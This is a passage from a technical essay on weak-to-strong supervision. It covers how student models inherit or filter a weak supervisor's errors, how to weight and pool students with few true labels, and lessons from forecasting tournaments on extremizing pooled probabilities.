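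Different pretraining or a different architecture can do more, because it may change which of the supervisor's mistakes a student can copy, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. According to work that Li and Cai cite, panels of language-model judges make correlated errors, so a panel is equivalent to far fewer independent votes than it has members. By the formula above, ten students whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 reduce the error variance only as much as 1.6 independent students would.

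### Random and systematic mistakes

As the earlier examples showed, what shared error does to calibration depends on whether the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose again that it flips 20% of labels at random. An event with probability p gets the label "yes" with probability

q = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

A student that learns the frequencies of these labels exactly will output 0.77 when the correct probability is 0.95, and 0.23 when it is 0.05. Its outputs always stay between 0.2 and 0.8. Every student of this supervisor learns the same compressed scale, so the error is entirely shared. Averaging removes any noise specific to individual students, but the pooled probability is still 0.77 where it should be 0.95.

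Anyone who knows the flip rate can undo this distortion exactly with p = (q − 0.2)/0.6. Multiplying the pool's log-odds by a single factor only approximates this correction, because the right factor depends on the learned probability. It is 1.7 for a learned probability of 0.56, 2.4 for 0.77 and 3.4 for 0.794. The weak labels alone aren't enough to determine the flip rate. An error-free supervisor labelling events with a probability of 0.77 would produce the same share of "yes" labels as this supervisor does for events with a probability of 0.95.

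Symmetric flips don't change accuracy, since a correct probability of 0.5 is still learned as 0.5. But if the supervisor misses 30% of the true "yes" answers and wrongly says "yes" to only 5% of the others, a correct probability of p is learned as 0.05 + 0.65p. An event with a probability of 0.6 then gets 0.44, so every student wrongly answers "no", and so does their pool.

Suppose the supervisor is still right 80% of the time, but its mistakes all fall on one recognizable type of question, such as those with a double negative. The students learn the pattern and give the supervisor's answer a probability of 0.95 on every question, so they are all confidently wrong on the same 20% of questions, and their pool's log loss is 0.64. Someone who assumes that averaging has made the pool underconfident might double its log-odds, which raises the probability from 0.95 to 0.997 and the log loss to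 1.18. If nobody can tell which questions are affected, the best single confidence is 0.8, with a log loss of 0.50. Reaching it requires multiplying the pool's log-odds by 0.47, which moves the pool towards the base rate.

The two supervisors are equally accurate but require opposite corrections. Burns and colleagues' experiments also suggest that both the number and the structure of a supervisor's errors matter. Real supervisors presumably make both kinds of mistake, in proportions that vary by task.

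### Which mistakes a student inherits

A pattern in the supervisor's mistakes does harm only if the student can learn it. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give bounds under which a student corrects its supervisor's mistakes when it can't fit them without making additional errors. For example, if a supervisor mislabels a few film reviews that the student can't distinguish from hundreds of correctly labelled ones, the student can copy those mistakes only by getting the others wrong.

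Li and Cai turn this idea into exact formulas by using squared error and a linear learner. For probabilities, the squared error is the excess Brier score, meaning the amount by which a forecaster's Brier score is worse than the score of the correct probabilities. Linear learners include ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) on the features of a frozen pretrained model. In the simplest case the student is a projection: of all the functions it can represent, it picks the one closest to the labels. The part of the supervisor's error that the student inherits and the part that it filters out then add up exactly:

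supervisor's squared error = inherited part + filtered part

student's squared error = inherited part + A

A is the error the same student would have if it were trained on true labels. The student beats its supervisor exactly when the filtered part is larger than A, so supervisors with an average error of 5 could produce students with an error of either 3 or 6.

With several supervisors, these formulas mean that a supervisor's accuracy is an unreliable guide to its value. Take two supervisors with unrelated errors.

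| | Inherited part | Filtered part | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 0.1 | 8.9 | 9 |
| Supervisor B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

The combined labels are most accurate with weights of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, but a student trained on them inherits an error of 0.73. The best weights for the student are the reverse, 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, which leave an inherited error of 0.09. The inherited error is thus about eight times as large with the most accurate labels, and Li and Cai prove that this ratio has no upper limit. Knowing the size of every supervisor's error and all the correlations between those errors isn't enough to determine the student's error. If the student's class is rich enough, the inherited part can be anything from zero to the whole error of the combined labels.

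Their examples of redundant supervisors show that pooling can improve the labels without improving the student. Let u be an error pattern of size 1 that the student can represent and v one of size 1 that it can't. If one supervisor's error is u + v and another's is u − v, averaging their labels cancels v and halves the squared error from 2 to 1. But the student would have filtered out v anyway, and it inherits u whether it trains on the average or on either supervisor's labels, so averaging doesn't improve the student. Suppose we replace the second supervisor with one whose error is 2v. Its squared error is 4, and no positive weight on it improves the combined labels, yet a student that trains on it alone inherits no error.

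How often real supervisors behave like this remains open. In simulations by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai constructed both sets of errors and tested no language models.

Most learners also shrink their predictions towards zero or some other default, which gives errors another way to cancel. Suppose the correct value is 1 and the student always predicts half the value of its label. Trained on the true label, it predicts 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. If the supervisor wrongly labels the value as 2, the student predicts exactly 1. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves a related result for ridge regression, in which a student's penalty can compensate for a supervisor whose own penalty was too weak.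 The correction comes from a match between one supervisor and one training procedure, so averaging several students trained in the same way does not change it.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) also finds, for high-dimensional linear regression, that the student copies the supervisor's error in the directions it learns. The student strongly dampens that error in the remaining directions. The paper also finds that if the supervisor's structure prevents it from capturing part of the target, the student discards that part too, even where it could have learned it from true labels. Pooling such students cannot recover the missing part, because none of them has learned it.

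Filtering can be very effective in favourable cases. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes two-layer random feature networks, treating wider networks as stronger. For a simple class of targets, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so a supervisor whose error is ten times smaller gives a student whose error is about a hundred times smaller. This is the best possible scaling, since it matches a lower bound that Medvedev and colleagues had proved. With other targets or stopping times, the gain is smaller or disappears.

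The analysis so far covers one student, or several with the same learner. Students with different architectures may filter out different supervisor mistakes. Suppose the supervisor's error contains a pattern that only one of two students can represent. That student inherits a squared error of 4 from the pattern, and the other inherits none. Averaging their predictions halves the pattern, which leaves a squared error of 1. This is better than the students' average error of 2 but worse than the second student's error of 0, and without true labels nobody knows which student is better.

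### What unlabelled questions cannot settle

Unlabelled questions are usually plentiful, but Li and Cai show that using the students' agreement on them to decide whom to trust can fail however many there are. They construct two worlds that differ only in the true answers, with the same questions, the same labels from each supervisor and the same students trained on those labels.

Each question has three independent features, u, z and v, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. One supervisor's labels are 2u + z + v and the other's are −2u + z − v. The correct value is u/2 + v in one world and −(u/2 + v) in the other. A student can use u and z but not v, so students trained on the two supervisors' labels predict 2u + z and −2u + z, respectively.

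We can read these values as probabilities if we divide them by ten and add 0.5. On a question where all three features are +1, the supervisors then give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and their students give 0.8 and 0.4. The correct probability is 0.65 in one world and 0.35 in the other. The table keeps the original scale.

| Squared error | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −(u/2 + v) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
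| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Equal mixture of the two students | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Best mixture of the two students | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Weights of the best mixture | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

A mixture that puts weight t on the first student predicts (4t − 2)u + z. In one world, the part of the truth that the student can represent is u/2, so the best t solves 4t − 2 = 1/2, which gives 5/8. In the other world, that part is −u/2, and the best t is 3/8. Using either world's best weight in the other world gives an error of 3 instead of 2. Whether training helps also depends on the world. The student of supervisor 1 is worse than its supervisor by 1 in one world and better by 3 in the other, so no method without true labels can have better than a 50% chance in both worlds of correctly telling whether the student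 beats its supervisor.

Every method that chooses weights without true labels has an expected excess error of at least 0.25 in at least one of the two worlds. Equal weights have an expected excess error of 0.25 in both, so no other choice has a better guarantee in this example. The equal mixture also has lower error than the better supervisor (2.25 versus 3.25). This is a good argument for plain averaging when true labels are missing, though the example's symmetry favors equal weights.

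We can learn from predictions how the supervisors' errors differ, but not what error they share. If we add any function to the truth and subtract it from every supervisor's error, all the labels stay the same. The shared error also changes which weights are best, so ignoring it causes more than a constant error. The same argument applies to a pool of students already trained on one supervisor's labels, because their predictions stay the same if the truth changes but the labels don't.

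Stronger assumptions recover some of the missing information. Methods that infer reliability from agreement usually assume that supervisors' errors are unrelated to each other. Li and Cai show that choosing weights for students instead requires each supervisor's error to be unrelated to the predictions of the *other* supervisors' students. If this holds, there are at least three supervisors, and each student's predictions have some relation to the truth, then unlabelled questions determine everything needed for the weights except one number.

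Each supervisor's label in this model is a multiple a of the truth plus an error. Doubling the truth and halving every a leaves the labels unchanged, so unlabelled data can't determine the scale of a. If we measure probabilities from one half, the random-flip supervisor fits the model exactly, with a = 0.6. Here a is the factor by which the supervisor has compressed the truth, which we need to know to correct the students' confidence. So even an assumption strong enough to settle the relative weights doesn't determine how far the pool should be from one half. We can't rely on this assumption for students of a single supervisor anyway, because their predictions all share the supervisor's systematic mistakes.

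### What true labels buy

A small set of true labels can supply much of what is missing. With plenty of unlabelled questions, choosing weights for m students requires estimating at most m − 1 numbers, however complicated the students are. With n randomly chosen true labels, Li and Cai's bound on the expected excess error is a noise term times m − 1, divided by n. For yes-or-no questions and a starting guess of one half, the noise term is 0.25, so the bound on the expected excess Brier score is 0.25(m − 1)/n.

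| What the true labels estimate | 100 true labels | 1,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for 16 students | 0.0375 | 0.00375 |
| Weights for 5 students | 0.0100 | 0.00100 |
| The one missing number, under the assumption above | 0.0025 | 0.00025 |

In the opening case, averaging five students' probabilities gave a Brier score 0.032 better than the students' mean score. With a hundred labels, fitting five weights adds much less error than that, but fitting 16 could add more. Both comparisons use upper bounds on the added error, but Li and Cai also prove that no method can beat the (m − 1)/n rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

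The excess error from estimating weights depends on where the best weights lie. In a simulation, as the number of candidates grew from 2 to 512, the scaled excess error rose from 0.5 to 7.1 when one candidate was clearly best, but from 1 to 511 when the best weights were spread over all the candidates. Students that differ only in their seed are in the second situation because none stands out. Equal weights are then already close to optimal, so estimating weights would use up true labels for almost no improvement.

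True labels can also be used to check whether a student beats the labels it was trained on. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so detecting half the margin takes four times as many labels. The number needed depends less on how many comparisons one makes than on how different they are. In simulations with a 10% chance of any error, about 100 to 110 labels sufficed for 2 to 256 copies of the same comparison, while for independent comparisons the number rose from 175 to 749.

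If the supervisors' training procedures are known exactly, even fewer true labels can be enough, because the equations for those procedures determine part of the target. Such exact knowledge is hardly ever available for language models or people. With enough true labels, training on them directly might also work better. In one simulation where the target depended mostly on a few directions, a well-tuned ridge regression on true labels alone overtook the weak supervisors after a few dozen labels. The weak supervisors remain more accurate for longest when the target is complicated relative to the number of true labels and some mixture of students comes close to it.

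Randomly chosen labels can also miss rare types of question. If the supervisor's systematic mistakes all concern a type that makes up 1% of questions, 100 random labels have a 37% chance of including no example of it. The check will then not reveal the mistakes, and the pool will still give high probabilities to wrong answers on that type. Selecting some true labels from the types where a mistake seems likely would help, but Li and Cai's guarantees cover only random selection.

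### Tuning confidence against weak labels

Someone who has no true labels may want to fit the pool's confidence to held-out weak labels instead. In the earlier example of the systematic supervisor, suppose that the students give its answers a probability of 0.95 but match 99% of its labels on new questions.

| | Random mistakes | Systematic mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Pool's probability for its answer | 0.77 | 0.95 |
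| How often the weak label agrees | 77% | 99% |
| How often the answer is true | 95% | 80% |
| Log-odds factor that fits the weak labels | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Log-odds factor that fits the truth | 2.4 | 0.47 |

If the mistakes are random, the pool already matches the weak labels, so fitting to those labels changes nothing and the pool stays underconfident. If the mistakes are systematic, the fit makes an overconfident pool even more overconfident. Using more weak labels makes the fitted factors more precise but doesn't correct them.

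Weak labels have one legitimate use here, which is to correct a pool whose probabilities have moved too close to the base rate through averaging. Fitting the pool to held-out weak labels can give a good estimate of the label the supervisor would give. Estimating the correct answer takes a second step, which adjusts for the supervisor's errors. If those errors are purely random flips, the adjustment requires only the flip rate, which can be estimated from a modest set of true labels. A single factor can't correct systematic mistakes, because the adjustment depends on which kinds of question are affected.

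### Where the linear theory stops

Fine-tuning a language model breaks the assumption of linearity. It updates the model's internal features as well as its final layer, and which features it strengthens depends on the labels. Researchers also often choose the learning rate or stopping time separately for each set of labels, which makes even a linear learner nonlinear overall. The usual log loss breaks linearity too. A logistic regression on frozen features, trained on the average of two sets of labels, generally doesn't equal the average of the regressions trained on each set. So for language models, only experiments can show whether pooling labels or pooling students is better. Nonlinearity also lets students that differ only in their seed make somewhat different mistakes, some of which pooling can cancel.

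Li and Cai's results about choosing weights carry over better than the rest. Trained students are fixed functions, and a weighted average of fixed functions is linear in the weights, however the functions were produced. The result on how many true labels are needed to choose the weights therefore also applies to a linear pool of fine-tuned models. It doesn't apply to a logarithmic pool, and whether it holds for scores other than squared error is an open question.

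Some theory goes beyond linear students. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyze a linear convolutional network that supervises a two-layer nonlinear one. When data are abundant, the student corrects the supervisor's wrong labels early in training, but they observe that further training can make the student worse. When data are scarce, the student overfits, which may or may not do harm, depending on the amount of data. Moniri and Hassani also treat a nonlinear case, in which the student learns easy features from the supervisor and relies on its own pretraining for hard ones that the supervisor can't capture. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, address a different question, whether averaging over possible supervisors helps, and tie the student's advantage to how closely it approximates such an average.

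Stopping training late can also affect calibration. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states a bound under which a student whose predictions are close to its supervisor's must have a similar calibration error. For yes-or-no questions, the two errors could differ by at most √(1 − e^(−D)), where D is the average KL divergence from the supervisor's predictions to the student's.

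As stated, this bound is too strong. Suppose half of all answers are "yes" and the supervisor always outputs 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated. A student outputs 0.51 whenever the answer is "yes" and 0.49 whenever it is "no". Its probabilities are almost the same as the supervisor's, so the bound limits its calibration error to about 0.014. But its actual calibration error is 0.49, because the answer is always "yes" when it outputs 0.51 and always "no" when it outputs 0.49. Bins wide enough to put 0.49 and 0.51 together would hide this error, so the bound may still be a fair guide to calibration error as people usually measure it.

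Yao and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models to supervise larger ones in choosing the more harmless of two replies. The supervisors had accuracies of 90.95% and 92.45% and expected calibration errors of 0.042 and 0.049. As the students made more passes over the weak labels, their accuracy and calibration error both fell towards the supervisors' figures, and the largest GPT-2 student ended up less accurate than its supervisor. Calibration improved only because the supervisors were better calibrated than their students, so a badly calibrated supervisor would presumably make its students' calibration worse.

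Longer training on the same weak labels should also reduce what a pool can gain. As the students' predictions get closer to the supervisor's, they also get closer to each other, and the supervisor's errors make up a larger share of the students' remaining error. Stopping earlier lets the students differ more from the supervisor, but choosing the best stopping point again requires true labels.

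## Forecasting tournaments: moving pooled probabilities away from the base rate

Researchers have compared ways of pooling human forecasts of world events by checking them against the true answers, which become known for every question, often within months. Such answers are usually unavailable for weakly supervised students. A simple rule that has repeatedly done well is to average the forecasts and then multiply the log-odds of the result by a factor d greater than 1. This correction, called extremizing, counteracts the underconfidence that averaging causes when forecasters hold separate evidence. The right d depends on why the average is underconfident, and only some of the causes in human crowds also exist among students of one supervisor.

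### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, ran a tournament in which research groups competed to assign the most accurate probabilities to geopolitical events. The Good Judgment Project won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. The project began with 2,246 people, recruited through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and they earned $150 in the first year if they answered enough questions, regardless of accuracy.

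A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Over the two years, 199 questions closed, after an average of 102 days. Forecasters could revise their probabilities as often as they liked until a question closed. The project calculated each person's Brier score for every day, then averaged the scores over days and questions. It summed the squared differences between forecast and outcome for both possible outcomes, so halving its figures gives the usual scale from 0 to 1.

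The researchers randomly assigned people to different training and ways of working. Some forecast alone, some forecast alone but saw the spread of other people's answers, some discussed the questions in online teams, and some traded in a prediction market. After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, the "superforecasters", into five teams of 12. In the second year, untrained people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.23 in a question's first week and 0.13 in its last. Untrained team members scored 0.19 and 0.08, and superforecasters scored 0.125 and 0.035.

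In *The Good Judgment Project*, Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012) compared ways of pooling the first year's forecasts. Starting from a plain average, they tried giving more weight to people who did well on tests of intelligence, numeracy and political knowledge, giving less weight to older forecasts, and moving the average away from 0.5. Moving the average helped most, and the test-based weights helped least. The prediction markets beat a plain average of the teams' forecasts, but the teams' average beat the markets after all three adjustments.

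According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Training, teamwork, selection and pooling all contributed to those margins, which therefore don't measure the benefit of extremizing.

The project's formula for moving a pooled probability p was

new p = pᵈ / (pᵈ + (1 − p)ᵈ)

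which is the same as multiplying its log-odds by d. Ungar and colleagues used a d of 3 to 4. They also found that extremizing each forecast first and averaging afterwards worked much less well. Take forecasts of 0.9 and 0.4 and a d of 2.5. Their average is 0.65, which becomes 0.82. But if we extremize the two forecasts first, they become 0.996 and 0.27, and their average is only 0.63, because the correction has also strengthened the forecast on the wrong side of one half. This problem does not arise with the logarithmic pool, where multiplying the log-odds before or after averaging gives the same answer.

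### One factor for the average log-odds

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, derived a version of this rule from a model of how experts err. In the model, an expert's log-odds are the correct log-odds divided by d, plus a random error. Averaging over many experts removes most of the random error, and multiplying by d restores the lost confidence:

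log(p/(1−p)) = d × the average of log(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ))

With d = 1 this is the equally weighted logarithmic pool. With d equal to the number of members, it multiplies all their odds together, as if their evidence were independent. A factor in between treats the evidence as partly separate. In the opening case, where five students gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, it has these effects:

| Factor d | Pooled probability |
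|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 1.16 | 0.76 |
| 1.73 | 0.85 |
| 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 3.92 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.993 |

Satopää, Baron and colleagues tested the rule on more than 1,300 experts' forecasts of 69 geopolitical events. According to the review *Aggregating forecasts*, the rule had a better Brier score than the average probability, the median, the logarithmic pool and the beta-transformed linear pool. Even without extremizing, the average of the log-odds did better than the average probability and the median.

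The best factor was between 1.16 and 3.92. For the five students, those two values give pooled probabilities of 0.76 and 0.98. Moving the pooled probability from 0.73 to 0.98 lowers the log loss by 0.29 if the answer is "yes" and raises it by 2.61 if the answer is "no", so it lowers the average loss only if at least 90% of such answers turn out to be "yes".

The same review notes that the experts' forecasts did not follow the distribution the model assumes. The rule's success is therefore better evidence that averages of human forecasts needed extremizing than that the model correctly explains why.

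### Why human averages are too cautious

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, offer two explanations, noise and missing information.

Noise in individual forecasts biases their average because the probability scale ends at 0 and 1. Suppose the evidence justifies a probability of 0.9, and two forecasters make equal and opposite errors of 1.5 on the log-odds scale. They report 0.98 and 0.67. The average is only 0.82, because the upward error adds 0.08 to the probability while the downward error subtracts 0.23. Averaging the log-odds gives exactly 0.9, because the errors cancel on that scale. The median of a large group will also be close to 0.9, as long as errors in either direction are equally common.

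Extremizing improved the median too, which puzzled the researchers. They had first thought that noise was the whole explanation, but in that case the median should have needed no correction. Their second explanation is that sensible forecasters allow for what they don't know. Someone who has seen one or two strong pieces of evidence for an event may reason that the rest could point the other way, and report 0.6 instead of 0.9. This caution may make that person better calibrated, so it isn't a bias. But if everyone says 0.6 for different reasons, the group knows more than any member allowed for. The mean, the median and the average log-odds all keep the members' caution, so all three need extremizing.

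In Baron and colleagues' model, forecasters keep a fraction c of the log-odds that the full evidence would justify, so multiplying the median's log-odds by 1/c corrects the median. The mean needs a larger factor to correct for noise as well. Baron and colleagues fitted both factors to 80 two-outcome questions from the project's first year, after grouping the forecasters on each question by self-rated expertise.

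| Group and pool | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both explanations, since the mean needs a larger factor than the median and the less expert group needs a larger factor than the more expert one. If the model is right, the more expert forecasters reported 56% of the log-odds that the full evidence justified, and the less expert ones reported 43%.

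The less expert group did slightly worse before the correction and slightly better after it. Perhaps its members knew more collectively, even though each knew less. But Baron and colleagues chose each correction factor to minimize the error on these same questions, which makes the corrected forecasts look more accurate than they are and favors the group that needed the larger correction.

The factors are also less certain than the reported errors of 0.03 to 0.09 suggest. Those errors are the standard deviations of the fitted factor when one question at a time is left out, and dropping one question out of 80 or so barely changes the data. The usual jackknife formula multiplies this spread by about nine to get a standard error, which gives roughly 0.45 for the factor of 2.43 and 0.8 for the factor of 3.08. Both factors are clearly above 1, but the difference between them could easily be chance,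 even if using the same questions for both groups makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

Ungar and colleagues add that the factor should depend on the question. Experts predict exchange rates hardly better than an average newspaper reader, so forecasters have little reason to be cautious on the grounds that others know more. If the question is about a rigged election in an obscure country, somebody knows the answer but most people don't, so the average forecast is much too cautious. Asking people how much they know doesn't solve the problem, because the forecasters were poor judges of how much they knew relative to the group.

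### How much evidence the forecasters share

In the earlier example, where two forecasters both said 0.8, the correct pooled probability was 0.94 if they had separate signals and 0.8 if they had the same one. No formula that uses only the two forecasts can be right in both cases.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, build this dependence on shared evidence into their partial-information model. In this model, the evidence on a question consists of many small pieces, some for the event and some against, and the event happens if their total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces and reports the correct probability given that sum. All the forecasters are therefore calibrated, and they differ only because they have seen, or chosen to use, different evidence.

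In the simplest version, every forecaster sees a share δ of all the evidence, and any two have a fraction λ of their evidence in common. The best pool of n forecasts then multiplies their average by

d = γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = n / (1 + (n − 1)λ)

The model uses the probit scale instead of log-odds. A forecast's probit is the point on a standard normal curve with the forecast probability to its left, and averaging probits gives almost the same results as averaging log-odds. The quantity γ acts as an effective number of independent forecasters. Its formula has the same form as the one by which ten students whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 count as 1.6 independent students.

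Suppose that two forecasters each see 30% of the evidence and both say 0.7.

| Evidence in common (λ) | Factor d | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.65 | 0.92 |
| Half | 1.44 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Even for ten forecasters who share 90% of their evidence, the factor would be only 1.12, which would move a unanimous forecast of 0.7 to 0.72. Adding forecasters makes little difference when they share nearly all their evidence.

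The model also lets us estimate δ and λ without knowing the outcomes. Well-informed forecasters tend to give probabilities far from 0.5, and forecasters who share much of their evidence tend to give similar ones. Both inferences rely on the forecasters being calibrated. If they are overconfident, the method overestimates how much they know.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar applied the partial-information pool to 44 superforecasters' predictions on 123 questions. It had a Brier score of 0.123, compared with 0.128 for both the average log-odds and the average probit, and 0.132 for the average probability. It was also better calibrated than the others and better at separating events that happened from those that didn't. However, its lead of 0.005 over the next-best methods is small for 123 questions, of which only 23 had the answer "yes".

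They also report that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing, which they attribute to team members sharing evidence. The improvement in their own test doesn't necessarily contradict this, because those forecasts came from the first three days of each question, when team members may not yet have shared much of what they knew.

In the model, experts don't always need less extremizing. If the overlap in their evidence stays the same, giving every forecaster more evidence raises the factor, because the group has more to combine. Experts need a smaller factor only if they also have more evidence in common, as colleagues who read the same reports probably do. Baron and colleagues also predict a smaller factor for experts, but in their model the reason is that experts allow less for missing information. The tournament data don't distinguish between these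 explanations.

### Bias, information and noise

A pool can improve on its members by cancelling their noise, combining their information, or correcting a bias they share. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, separate these three effects with the bias-information-noise model. Bias is a systematic error in how forecasters interpret the evidence, information is the part of their forecasts' variation that relates to the outcome, and noise is the part that doesn't.

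Researchers applied a wide range of pooling methods to forecasts from geopolitical tournaments. Simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and Bayesian methods also reduced bias and extracted more information from the group. In the Good Judgment Project's experiments, noise reduction also accounted for most of the benefit of training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together, even though the training was designed to reduce bias.

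The result for simple averaging fits the theory, in which averaging cancels noise but makes poor use of separate evidence.

### When the average should move the other way

Extremizing can fail even if every forecaster is calibrated. Suppose one forecaster knows everything a colleague knows and more. The colleague says 0.8, the better-informed forecaster says 0.6, and their average is 0.7. The correct pooled probability is 0.6, so the average should move towards one half. Lichtendahl and colleagues call this correction anti-extremizing, and find that pools need it more often when the members' probabilities lie on both sides of the base rate. If the better-informed forecaster had said 0.4 instead, the average would be 0.6, on the wrong side of one half.

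The partial-information model shows how common such cases can be. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar prove that, unless all forecasters have the same amount of evidence, moving the average probit slightly outwards is more likely to bring it closer to the full-information forecast than further from it. If two forecasters each see 30% of the evidence and share half of what they see, their combined evidence justifies a more extreme forecast than the average on 74% of questions. If they share 90%, this falls to only 60%. On the other questions, the average is already too extreme or on the wrong side of one half.

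Overconfident members are another reason to anti-extremize. After their work on the first year's questions, Baron and colleagues found cases where the best factor was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already much too extreme. Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2022), in *Skew-Adjusted Extremization*, likewise describe pooled forecasts as underconfident only in certain contexts.

The result also depends on where the correction starts, as in the earlier rain example. The tournament researchers moved forecasts away from 0.5, but only 19% of the events in the superforecasters' 123 questions happened. With a factor of 1.73, a pooled forecast of 0.30 becomes 0.19 if the correction starts from 0.5, and 0.40 if it starts from the base rate.

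### Metaculus and a factor from theory

A factor fitted to past questions may not suit new ones, because the forecasters, the questions and the amount of shared evidence can all change. Neyman and Roughgarden looked for a factor that needs no track record. As Neyman explains, they let an adversary choose what the experts know, subject to a condition which says roughly that each further expert adds less new information than the one before. They then asked which pool does best in the worst case. The answer is to average the forecasts and move the average away from the prior expectation by

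d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

The factor is 1.29 for two experts, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the group grows. With many experts, the extremized average guarantees about 39% more of the possible improvement over the prior than a plain average does.

This is a guarantee against the worst case, so it is a poor guide for someone who knows how much the experts' evidence overlaps. Five experts with exactly the same evidence satisfy the condition, and the formula still gives 1.53, though the right factor is 1. The theorem also concerns averages of numerical estimates under squared error, so it does not cover multiplying average log-odds by the factor, though that is a plausible extension.

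Metaculus, a public forecasting site, provides a practical test of that extension. The table shows the scores of several pools on 899 yes-or-no questions with known answers. Every pool gives recent forecasts more weight than older ones.

| Pool | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Average log-odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Average log-odds, best factor in hindsight (1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
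| Average log-odds, theoretical factor | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Average log-odds, theoretical factor, measured from the base rate | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The theoretical factor did almost as well as the one fitted to the answers, which is encouraging for anyone without a track record. Measuring from the base rate improved the Brier score by as much again. But that base rate, 36%, came from the same 899 questions, so a forecaster at the time could not have known it exactly.

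Larger factors did worse. On about 850 Metaculus questions, a factor of 2.5 hardly changed the Brier score of the average log-odds (0.117 to 0.116) but raised the log loss from 0.371 to 0.387. Whether extremizing seems to work can therefore depend on the score used. Yet 2.5 is well inside the range of 1.16 to 3.92 from the geopolitical data, and Ungar and colleagues used 3 to 4. Their factors were larger partly because they were extremizing an average of probabilities, which noise also pulls towards 0.5.

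The need for extremizing may also change over time. The Metaculus community's forecasts seem to have been more underconfident before 2020 than afterwards. An extremizing factor fitted to the early questions would then be too large for the later ones, since the forecasters had already corrected some of their underconfidence.

On Metaculus, extremizing also mattered less than another choice, which was to give recent forecasts more weight. The average log-odds had a Brier score of 0.130 with neither adjustment. Extremizing alone improved this to 0.126, while weighting by recency alone improved it to 0.116. Old forecasts lack evidence that has since become available, and extremizing can't add that evidence because it only adjusts the pool's overall confidence.

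Newer theory covers the case where the person pooling the forecasts doesn't know the base rate. If the experts' evidence is independent given the outcome, a fixed rule that adds up their log-odds with suitable weights comes close to the best possible worst-case guarantee using only the forecasts. Independence is again the assumption that student models with the same supervisor are least likely to meet.

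### From forecasters to students

The Good Judgment Project's forecasters read different newspapers, knew different regions and drew on different comparisons, whereas students that differ only in their random seed were pretrained on the same text and learned from the same weak labels. An older view holds that forecasters apply the same procedure to the same data and make many small mistakes. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar reject this view as implausible for human beings, but it describes these students almost literally. On that view, the private errors are noise, and averaging on a suitable scale is enough.

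The effect of noise near the ends of the scale carries over to students, but it may be small. In the earlier example, errors of 1.5 on the log-odds scale pulled an average probability from 0.9 down to 0.82. If two students err by only 0.5, one in each direction, they report 0.94 and 0.85, which average 0.89. Multiplying the log-odds of that average by 1.05 would correct this, and averaging the students' log-odds instead of their probabilities would avoid the problem.

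Missing information is a much weaker reason to move a pool of students' probabilities away from the base rate. A human forecaster who holds back because others may know more is often right, and the pool can use what the others know. A student may also give cautious probabilities, but the other students probably missed the same things it failed to learn from its supervisor. Students with different pretraining could each know some things the others don't, so pooling them might justify a factor somewhat above 1.

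A pool of students may still need a large factor because the supervisor flips labels at random, which makes every student, and therefore the pool, underconfident. Fitting one factor to a single student and another to the pool, using the same true labels, can help distinguish this cause from the effect of pooling. If both need a factor of 2, the supervisor's label noise is the more likely explanation. If the single student needs a factor of 1 and the pool's average log-odds need 2, the students probably have separate evidence, as people in a tournament do.

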